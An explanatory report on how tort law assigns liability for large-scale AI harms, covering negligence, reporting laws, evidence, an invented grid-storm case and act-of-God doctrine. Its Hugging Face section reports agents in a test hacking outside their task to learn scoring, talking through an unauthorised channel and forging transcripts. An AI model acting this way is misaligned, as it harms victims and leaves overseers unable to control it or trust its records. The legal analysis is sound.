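# Liability for large-scale AI harms: how causes are established and responsibility is assigned

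## What has to be decided after an AI disaster

Liability is the legal obligation to answer for a harm, usually by paying the people who suffered it. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges have built it case by case, and legislatures change it by statute. Tort law applies to AI companies without new legislation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including a company that trains AI models, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

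How courts will apply that duty to AI is much less settled. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that American courts have only begun to hear suits over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. Many of those suits concern harm to individuals, such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project to derive principles for AI harm from existing tort doctrine. The law is even less settled for large-scale harm, which means death, injury, damage or financial loss that comes from one event or linked series of events and is too large or widespread for ordinary claims to handle easily.

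Liability serves to compensate victims and deter harm, two purposes that Haykel names in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). It also assigns responsibility, with a court stating publicly who wronged whom. Ramakrishnan places this kind of justice between the parties at the core of tort doctrine, but thinks that preventing harm and preserving benefits may matter more for enormous risks, such as a biological catastrophe. Liability can also let a risky activity continue. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, treats it as a tool for managing the risks that people impose on one another even while doing useful things.

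One payment can serve all of these purposes after an ordinary car accident, but not after a disaster. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to avoid harms larger than its own worth. Victims of such harms also go partly unpaid. A public fund could pay them quickly, but if taxpayers finance it and nobody investigates fault, it does little to deter the next careless company.

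### What a claimant must prove

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the elements of a negligence claim in English law: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and loss. The duty goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone their conduct closely and foreseeably affects. American courts use much the same elements.

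To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss that courts compensate. The duty is broad for physical harm but narrow for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer owes that customer no duty, so the customer recovers nothing. To prove breach, the claimant must show that the defendant's conduct fell below reasonable care. In a product claim, the claimant must show a defect instead. Causation has a factual part, which is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and a legal part, called scope of liability, which limits the consequences for which a defendant is liable. Some serious harms may not count as compensable losses. For example, interference in an election may do great damage to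 a country without giving any individual voter a claim.

Three grounds of liability recur in the debate about AI. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts impose one form of it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and hesitate to add other activities to this category. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), its strict form arose because injured people had trouble proving that a manufacturer had been negligent. American states have not settled whether an AI model counts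 as a "product".

The AI system itself cannot be the defendant. Courts award damages against legal persons, including humans and companies, which can own property and therefore pay. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, courts trace the harm to a person, as they do with a faulty machine or a dog that bites, or treat the event as an act of God, an extraordinary natural event that reasonable care could not have prevented. Some old cases name objects in their titles, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). In such cases the court takes authority over the goods to settle who has a right to them, and does not hold the goods responsible.

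Alexander and colleagues doubt that this classification can last for every future system. Some scholars already see a "responsibility gap", in which how the law assigns responsibility no longer matches who people think should bear it. California has blocked the most obvious way to exploit such a gap, because Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. So for now, either a person or organisation pays for the harm, or the victims bear it themselves.

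### From developer to victim

Finding that person means tracing back through a supply chain. A developer trains a model. An integrator builds a product on it, for example by connecting the model to a company's software and specifying which actions it may take. A deployer runs the product, and a user gives it instructions. Van der Merwe and colleagues add other parties, including cloud providers, chip manufacturers and firms that fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose). One company can fill several roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also its integrator and deployer, and a developer that runs a model only inside its own laboratory may have no customers.

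The victim, at the end of the chain, may be a paying customer or a stranger. Companies along the chain usually settle by contract which of them will bear which costs. A stranger does not need a contract to be owed a duty of care, which extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. But the stranger lacks information that the companies have. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the integrator and the deployer know what they allowed the product to do, while the victim knows only about the harm itself, such as a power outage.

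### Four routes to large-scale harm

The simplest way for an AI system to cause a disaster is to malfunction, failing at the job someone gave it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that even developers often cannot predict specific failures or show that they will not occur. The fault may also lie outside the model, such as in the environment used to test it. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines.

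Deliberate misuse is different because there is an obvious wrongdoer. If a criminal uses a model to write the worm and then releases it, the criminal is liable. But criminals are often impossible to find and can rarely pay for a disaster, so the victims turn to the company that supplied the model without adequate safeguards. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect American states to disagree about such claims, as they already do about claims against gun manufacturers.

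In the third route, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) goes beyond its instructions. For example, a user tells it to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer wanted this, and in a narrow sense the agent did not malfunction, since it pursued its goal competently, though by means nobody had authorised. In a real case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a negligence claim against the user would be difficult, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and the user may be unable to foresee the one that does the damage.

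An AI failure can also worsen a natural hazard, as when a system that should have reduced the effects of a storm, flood or heatwave increases them. This is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues list energy management among the safety-critical uses in which the reliability of agents matters most. This route differs legally from the others because the victims would have lost something even if every machine had worked perfectly, and somebody has to estimate how much.

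An event can belong to more than one of these types. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, an outsider hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its own user. The outsider has misused the agent, and the agent has arguably also malfunctioned. The classification is still useful because the type of event tends to affect which element of the claim is most disputed. After a malfunction, the dispute is usually about breach or defect. After misuse or an agent's excess, it is usually about the limits of responsibility, and after a natural hazard, about factual causation.

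### What is unusual about AI

Courts have dealt with most of these difficulties before. An airliner has thousands of suppliers, and doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. With AI, several of these difficulties occur at once, and each makes the others worse.

One difficulty, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and harms are hard to trace to any particular design choice. A large part of the reason is that models are opaque. A model has billions or trillions of numerical parameters, which developers adjust automatically during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. An expert may reproduce a failure and still be unable to say which decision, by which company, caused it, whereas an engineer can examine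 a burst boiler and find the crack. Techniques for looking inside models rest on strong simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

Many copies of an AI model may also fail at once. Two power companies with different engineers will seldom make the same mistake in the same hour, but they might if both run agents built on one model. A few models underlie applications in health care, finance and many other sectors, so a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A defective car model also repeats one flaw many thousands of times, but the accidents happen on different days, so the manufacturer can recall the cars after the first few.

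Copies of an AI system could plausibly fail simultaneously, but Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found little empirical evidence of correlated failures among agents in real use. They also call it uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with AI-related harm.

### The storm case

An invented example makes the legal questions easier to follow. Its facts and figures are fictional.

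An AI agent is running a utility's electricity grid during a severe winter storm. An integrator built the agent on a developer's model, and the utility deployed it. The agent wrongly cuts supply to customers whom the grid could have kept connected and suppresses the alarms that would have alerted the utility's staff. People die or fall ill in unheated homes, and frozen pipes burst. Businesses that suffer no physical damage lose income because they cannot operate. This is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

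| Kind of loss | Total | Storm alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury and property damage | $4bn | $1bn | $3bn |
| Pure economic loss | $6bn | $1bn | $5bn |
| All losses | $10bn | $2bn | $8bn |

The example stipulates the figures for the storm alone. In a real case nobody could observe them, because the storm never happened without the failure, and the parties would dispute every estimate. The division by kind of loss matters as much as the total, because the duty of care is narrow for purely financial harm. The $5bn in the second row is therefore in much greater legal doubt than the $3bn above it. The example also leaves open why the agent acted as it did. The cause might be the developer's training, the integrator's design or the permissions that the utility granted, and the victims would not know which right after the storm.

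Someone would then have to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because a mistake or delay at one step limits what is possible at the next.

1. Who must restore control of the grid, warn the authorities and preserve the agent's logs? These duties apply before anyone has established fault, and lost evidence may never come back.
2. Was this a natural disaster, a human one or both? If the storm counts as an act of God, a defendant may escape some or all of the claims.
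3. How much of the $10bn would have been lost without the agent's failure?
4. On what ground is each company liable, if at all: negligence, a defective product or some form of strict liability?
5. Was harm of this general kind foreseeable, and did anyone's later act, such as an intrusion by a hacker, break the link between a company's conduct and the damage?
6. If more than one party is liable, what share does each of them bear, and can a victim collect the whole sum from any one of them?
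7. Who pays when the award exceeds the assets and insurance of everyone liable?
8. If the developer is in one country and the victims are in another, which country's courts and law govern the claims, and does either state bear any responsibility of its own? A court has to settle its own authority before it rules on anything else, but for the victims the hardest part may come at the very end, when they try to collect on a judgment abroad.

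## The first days: containing the harm, reporting it and keeping the evidence

In the storm case, someone first has to take the grid back from the agent and reconnect the customers it wrongly cut off. The duty to do this can't depend on a finding of fault, which would come years too late. American tort law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger, but it makes an exception for those who created the danger. Under section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on physical harm, someone whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the conduct was blameless.

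Under this principle, the utility would have to restore power, and a developer that learned of the fault would have to warn other utilities using the same model. But courts enforce the duty through a later lawsuit, so no official could use it to order anything on the night of the storm. Legislatures have begun to add specific duties for AI, most of them duties to report.

### Who must report, to whom and how soon

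California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, to report "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists loss of control that causes major property damage, but the statute does not.

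Property damage counts only through the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

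New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares some of California's definitions, but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Accounts differ on when the 72 hours begin. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* counts from the incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, count from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which can be much later. Both accounts date from the signing in December 2025, before the final amendment of March 2026.

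The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used as safety components in electricity supply, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | $1m per violation, for large developers only |
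| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Set by each member state |
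| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Reporting duties in the storm case would differ widely under these rules. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require the utility or the integrator to report, since neither company develops frontier models. The developer might also conclude that it has nothing to report. Wrongly disconnecting customers is not a cyberattack, so the developer's duty would depend on whether the agent's behaviour amounted to a "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. Ordinary electricity rules would require the utility to notify the Department of Energy of the blackout within hours, but that report would cover the grid, not the model. Under the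 EU's high-risk rules, once they apply, the provider would have two days to report, and the utility would have to inform the provider immediately.

A report is also of little use to victims. Under SB 53, it needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, so the developer need not attach logs. The bill also exempts these reports from California's public-records law, according to the copy hosted by the law firm Sidley, although the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

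### Clean up first, dispute later

American oil law requires much more of the company involved. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, makes the owner or operator of the ship or facility that the oil came from the "responsible party", whether or not it was careless. Federal officials direct the clean-up. Once the government has designated the source, the responsible party has 15 days to begin advertising how victims can claim, unless it denies the designation. A victim who has not reached a settlement within 90 days may sue or apply to a federal fund.

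Even a company that blames someone else for the entire spill must pay the victims first and seek the money from that party afterwards. A company loses the Act's act-of-God exception if it fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP began paying claims within weeks and set up a $20bn trust. It later recovered $4bn from Anadarko, a co-owner of the well.

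None of the three AI laws has an equivalent. The EU AI Act comes closest. It requires providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall non-compliant high-risk systems, and lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. These measures can stop further damage but do not compensate anyone for damage already done.

A legislature that wanted to copy the oil rule would have to decide whom to designate. Oil comes from a ship or well with an owner. In the storm case, the utility can switch off its own agent, but only the developer can repair or withdraw the model for every other grid that relies on it. Containment could therefore be divided between them fairly easily, but deciding who should pay first is harder. The deployer is easy to identify, but a small utility that had to pay first for a developer's mistake might go bankrupt before it recovered the money.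 The developer is usually richer, but it would have to pay for failures that came from permissions it never saw.

### Reconstructing what the system did

Paying compensation first postpones the argument about blame, but the evidence needed to settle it starts to disappear immediately. Investigators of the storm case would want the log of the agent's tool calls (the commands it uses to act on other software) and the replies it received. They would need its prompts, including the integrator's standing instructions and anything the utility's staff typed. A record of permissions would show whether someone had allowed the agent to suppress alarms or whether it had found a way around a restriction. They would also need the exact version of the model, because developers often update a model without changing the product's name, so the utility might be running a different model by the following week.

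No single company in the supply chain holds all of these records. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems partly address this by requiring systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of the harm.

American law relies more on the courts. A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side. The judge may also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion after 30 days could therefore destroy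 the best evidence in the case without leading to that instruction.

Investigators cannot replay the night exactly, even with complete records. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and small numerical differences between computing runs can change its output even when the operator turns that randomness off. Investigators can, however, run the model many times to estimate how often it fails. Suppose they give the recorded inputs to the same model version 1,000 times, and it wrongly cuts supply in 40 runs. The estimated failure rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5%. They then remove the agent's permission to suppress alarms and run it another 1,000 times. If only two runs fail, the permission probably contributed to the failure rate, although this does not prove why the agent acted as it did that night.

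Investigators cannot rule out the model as a cause just because it does not fail when rerun. After *n* runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Much lower rates matter for an agent that acts often. If it makes 1,000 independent decisions during a storm, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a given error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A rerun must also reproduce the agent's surroundings, such as the weather data and the grid's responses, and the agent may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test.

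Investigators also have to connect the action to an operator. The name on an account is weak evidence, because an intruder may be using someone else's credentials. Matching records from the victim and the suspected operator are stronger evidence, for example when both logs show the same machine name, account and time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous agent system. By then the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

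OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July started the investigation that led to its own agents on 20 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face had gone about a week after the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that could have alerted OpenAI earlier, but which the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious internal traffic to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took it offline and preserved its contents, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges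 that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages that agents had been leaving for one another, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI and Hugging Face attributed the incident to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These three matches are strong evidence, but the comparison depended on OpenAI checking its records and then contacting Hugging Face. Outsiders attributed the May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public repository of software for the programming language Ruby. Outsiders can follow the traces on public services and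 on the victim's machines, but they cannot see the operator's prompts, permissions and model versions unless the operator shares them or a court orders disclosure, as EU courts can under the new Product Liability Directive.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 events from its own logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. A victim without the expertise to run its own model would have lost time.

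Containment continued after the source of the attack was known. On 20 July OpenAI began shutting down the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. No law modelled on the Oil Pollution Act required OpenAI to carry out Hugging Face's repairs or pay for them.

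Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot reported that he decided not to sue. He asked for $100m, which The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* treats as a bill. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* describes the request as one for computing power for cyber defence and records of what the agents had done. The request does not establish whether OpenAI legally owed Hugging Face anything. In early August, Fortune (2026) called the affair a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, though such costs are different from compensation for a victim. It also reported that the agents had hacked four other services, whose details OpenAI had yet to disclose.

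### An investigation on the company's terms

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI had given no timetable for its report. The full accounts came out on 26 August, one from OpenAI and the other from two staff members of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and a researcher from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), who had worked at OpenAI's premises for six days.

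METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. About 95% were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI filled every role in the supply chain.

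All the records came from OpenAI, and the investigators' most useful work was testing whether they were complete. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much broader set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed it had found the agents that wrote six more. A court-appointed expert could run the same check on any company that selects which logs to hand over.

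Some of the records were false, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such substitutions. The substitutions METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An AI agent with enough access may be able to alter the evidence of what it did.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. In tests against about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. That would be accurate enough to put most events in order, but perhaps not to settle whether a warning came before or after a particular command. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could not query or rerun it. They delegated much of the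 reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed with the investigators on seven questions and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, and said that the report disclosed any important redactions OpenAI had made. A larger limitation was that the questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, which are what a negligence claim would be about. The public's information on both comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to also examine which parts of a model's training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and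 acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

METR also wrote that, while drafting and editing its report, it was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, although it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs the company's permission to return has some reason to soften their criticism.

The company has reason to keep an inquiry narrow, because claimants can use the findings against it. OpenAI states in its report that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Other developers can learn from that statement, but a claimant could use it to argue that a reasonable precaution had been available. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts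 admit the analysis that led to them. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the technical experts, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings confidential. OpenAI says it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its counsel. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of litigation.

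Reporting deadlines that run from discovery can add to the problem, since a company that does not investigate may never trigger them. The access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June, was discovered in August and was reported to the government on 10 September. The report came between 10 and 40 days after discovery, depending on the day in August. A report that late would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and might have missed California's 15-day one. Neither deadline would have shortened the time between June and August, when nobody had noticed the access. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search, and it found three cases in which its own models had done something similar, Fortune reported.

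The fines barely change this calculation. If the developer in the storm case expects to face claims for the $8bn difference the agent made, a $1m penalty for late reporting adds about 0.01% to its exposure. New York also softens the effect of a report. Berman and Oberfield explain that companies may qualify their reports by distinguishing what was within their control from what third parties did.

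Aviation and oil law offer stronger models. After an American air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with its own legal powers, and federal law bars parties from using its reports on the cause in suits for damages. Victims can still use its investigators' factual findings. This makes candour less risky for companies without depriving claimants of the evidence. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company that fails to report a spill it knows about loses both its limit on liability and its defences. For a company facing an $8bn claim, losing either would matter far more than a $1m fine.

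## Natural or human cause: how the classification decides who pays

An oil company that fails to report a spill can lose several defences, including act of God. *Re-examining Acts of God* (Fraley, 2010) traces the idea to *Shelley's Case* of 1581, in which an English court held that a party's death had made a contract impossible to perform. Courts later extended it to harm from floods, blizzards and earthquakes, because they thought people should not pay for events they could not predict or prevent. In the storm case, the utility's lawyers would probably consider this defence first, because the storm was severe and would have done some damage whatever the agent did.

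### What the defendant has to prove

The Oil Pollution Act and CERCLA, the 1980 law that makes companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste, define an act of God in almost the same words. It must be an unanticipated grave natural disaster, or another natural phenomenon "of an exceptional, inevitable, and irresistible character", with effects that due care or foresight could not have prevented. Under both laws, it must also be the sole cause of the spill. Judges apply much the same test in ordinary tort suits, and the defendant has to prove every element.

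First, the event must be extraordinary for the place and season. *Industrial accidents, natural disasters and 'act of God'* (Faure, Liu and Wibisana, 2015) reviews how American courts have applied this requirement. In 1936 the California Supreme Court rejected the defence for a rainstorm that may have set a local record, because heavy rain was normal in the region. In 1971 North Dakota's highest court accepted it for rainfall more than twice the maximum expected once in a hundred years.

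The event must also be unforeseeable, judged by what a reasonable person would have expected. Courts usually treat an event as foreseeable if something similar has happened before in the same area, however rarely. In 1992 a shipowner argued that a storm had surprised its crew, but the court pointed to a bad-weather warning issued an hour earlier. Better forecasting narrows the defence, since a modern utility typically has days of warning before a severe winter storm.

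The third element, that the harm was unavoidable, covers both the event and its effects. The manufacturer Alcan dumped oily waste into a borehole connected to the Susquehanna River, and the waste ended up in the river after Hurricane Gloria in 1985. Nobody could have stopped the hurricane, but Alcan could have avoided dumping the waste.

Most defendants fail on the fourth element, sole cause. A Kentucky court explained in 1931 that if a person contributed to the harm, even by failing to act, the whole event is "humanized" and the defendant loses the defence. In *United States v. Barrier Industries* (1998), pipes at a hazardous-waste site burst during what the owner called an "unprecedented cold spell". The court rejected the defence, partly because people had contributed to the spill. Apex Oil lost in 2002 after its barges travelled down the flooded Mississippi behind a tug too weak for the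 current.

Under these precedents, the storm would not excuse the companies in the storm case from all liability. Even if the storm was extraordinary, it did not suppress the alarms or disconnect customers the grid could have kept supplying.

### Does the defence add anything to negligence?

According to Fraley, the legal scholar Denis Binder argues that courts should abandon the act of God defence because it merely restates the rules of negligence. He is largely right about negligence cases, because a defendant who could not have foreseen or prevented the harm was not careless, so the claim would fail anyway. The defence mainly affects the burden of proof, since the claimant normally has to prove carelessness but the defendant has to prove an act of God.

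The defence still matters under strict liability, because a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it took care. If an unprecedented earthquake splits the tanks of a company that is strictly liable for chemical leaks, the company needs some other rule to avoid paying. Faure and colleagues explain that the defence then concerns causation rather than fault. The two still overlap somewhat, because the federal definition depends on whether due care could have prevented the effects. Lawyers also disagree about whether the defence should exist under strict liability at all. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* would hold those who carry on abnormally dangerous activities liable even when an unexpected force of nature triggers the harm, but a New Mexico court refused to follow it in 1976.

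The economic case for a narrow defence depends on whether liability can help prevent accidents. Suppose a company takes *x* units of care at a cost of *w* each, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident would cause harm *A*. The expected cost to society is *wx + p(x)A*. It is lowest where *w = −p′(x)A*, when the last unit of care costs as much as the expected harm it prevents. For a true act of God, *p′(x)* is zero because more care would not make an accident less likely. Making the company pay would then not improve safety, and might drive it out of a useful business. But if more care would have helped, excusing the company weakens its incentive to take that care.

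In the storm case, the storm itself would have caused $2bn of losses however careful companies had been with the agent. Better testing, or a rule that the agent could not silence alarms, might have prevented much of the other $8bn. Liability for that $8bn can therefore change how companies behave before the next storm.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's sea wall was designed for a flood of 5.7 metres, but the tsunami was up to 13 metres high, according to Faure and colleagues. The water flooded the emergency generators in the basement, the cooling system failed, and three reactors melted down.

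Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accidents without proof of fault and without an upper limit, except for damage caused by "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The cause of an accident therefore determines whether the operator is liable and where the first compensation comes from.

| Cause of the accident | Operator liable? | First source of money |
|---|---|---|
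| Equipment failure or human error | Yes | Private insurance |
| Natural disaster that is not exceptional | Yes | Government indemnity, up to ¥120bn |
| Grave natural disaster of an exceptional character | No | Government relief for victims |

The government put Fukushima in the second category, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), remained liable. Serious earthquakes are predictable on that coast, and experts had reportedly warned that one could cause an accident at the plant. The government also had a financial interest in this conclusion, because if TEPCO had been exempt, the state would have had to look after the victims with no operator liable. TEPCO still needed public financing, since compensation in the first year came to about ¥1.25 trillion, ten times the indemnity.

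Legislators can also remove such an exemption. At the 1963 conference that produced the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, the United States and the Philippines proposed deleting it. Japan wanted each country to decide for itself, because insurers usually refused to cover natural disasters. Japan's position prevailed, but new nuclear treaties drawn up after the 1986 Chernobyl accident dropped the exemption. Japan, which had not joined the earlier treaties, kept it in its own law.

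TEPCO's shareholders separately sued former executives for failing to prevent the disaster. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.321 trillion, according to *News Watch* from CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* makes clear that the money would have gone to the company, not directly to victims.

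The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have acted on the available research, for example by moving emergency power to higher ground. Much of the dispute concerned a 2002 government earthquake assessment that indicated a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The High Court still held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). One of the 42 plaintiffs told Arab News (2025) that she intended to take the case to the Supreme Court.

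This ruling did not release TEPCO. The company was liable without fault, so victims did not need to prove that anyone had foreseen the tsunami, although the claim against the executives depended on such proof. Like the former executives, the state has so far avoided liability. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits by evacuees, leaving in place earlier rulings against TEPCO but not the government. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO was again ordered to pay compensation in October 2026.

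### Power lines and lightning

In California, who pays for wildfire damage can depend on what started the fire. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, courts require a utility to compensate property owners if its equipment was a substantial cause of the fire, even if the utility was not negligent. The doctrine comes from the state constitution, which requires compensation when a public use damages private property. Claims for deaths and injuries need a different legal ground, such as negligence.

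The Camp Fire of November 2018 killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. State investigators traced it to a transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Strong winds and dry vegetation spread the flames but did not free the company from liability. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and later agreed to a $13.5bn settlement with victims of several fires. In August 2020, lightning started the CZU Lightning Complex fires near Santa Cruz, which destroyed nearly 1,500 buildings. The buildings' owners could turn to insurance and public aid but had no claim against a utility for starting the fires.

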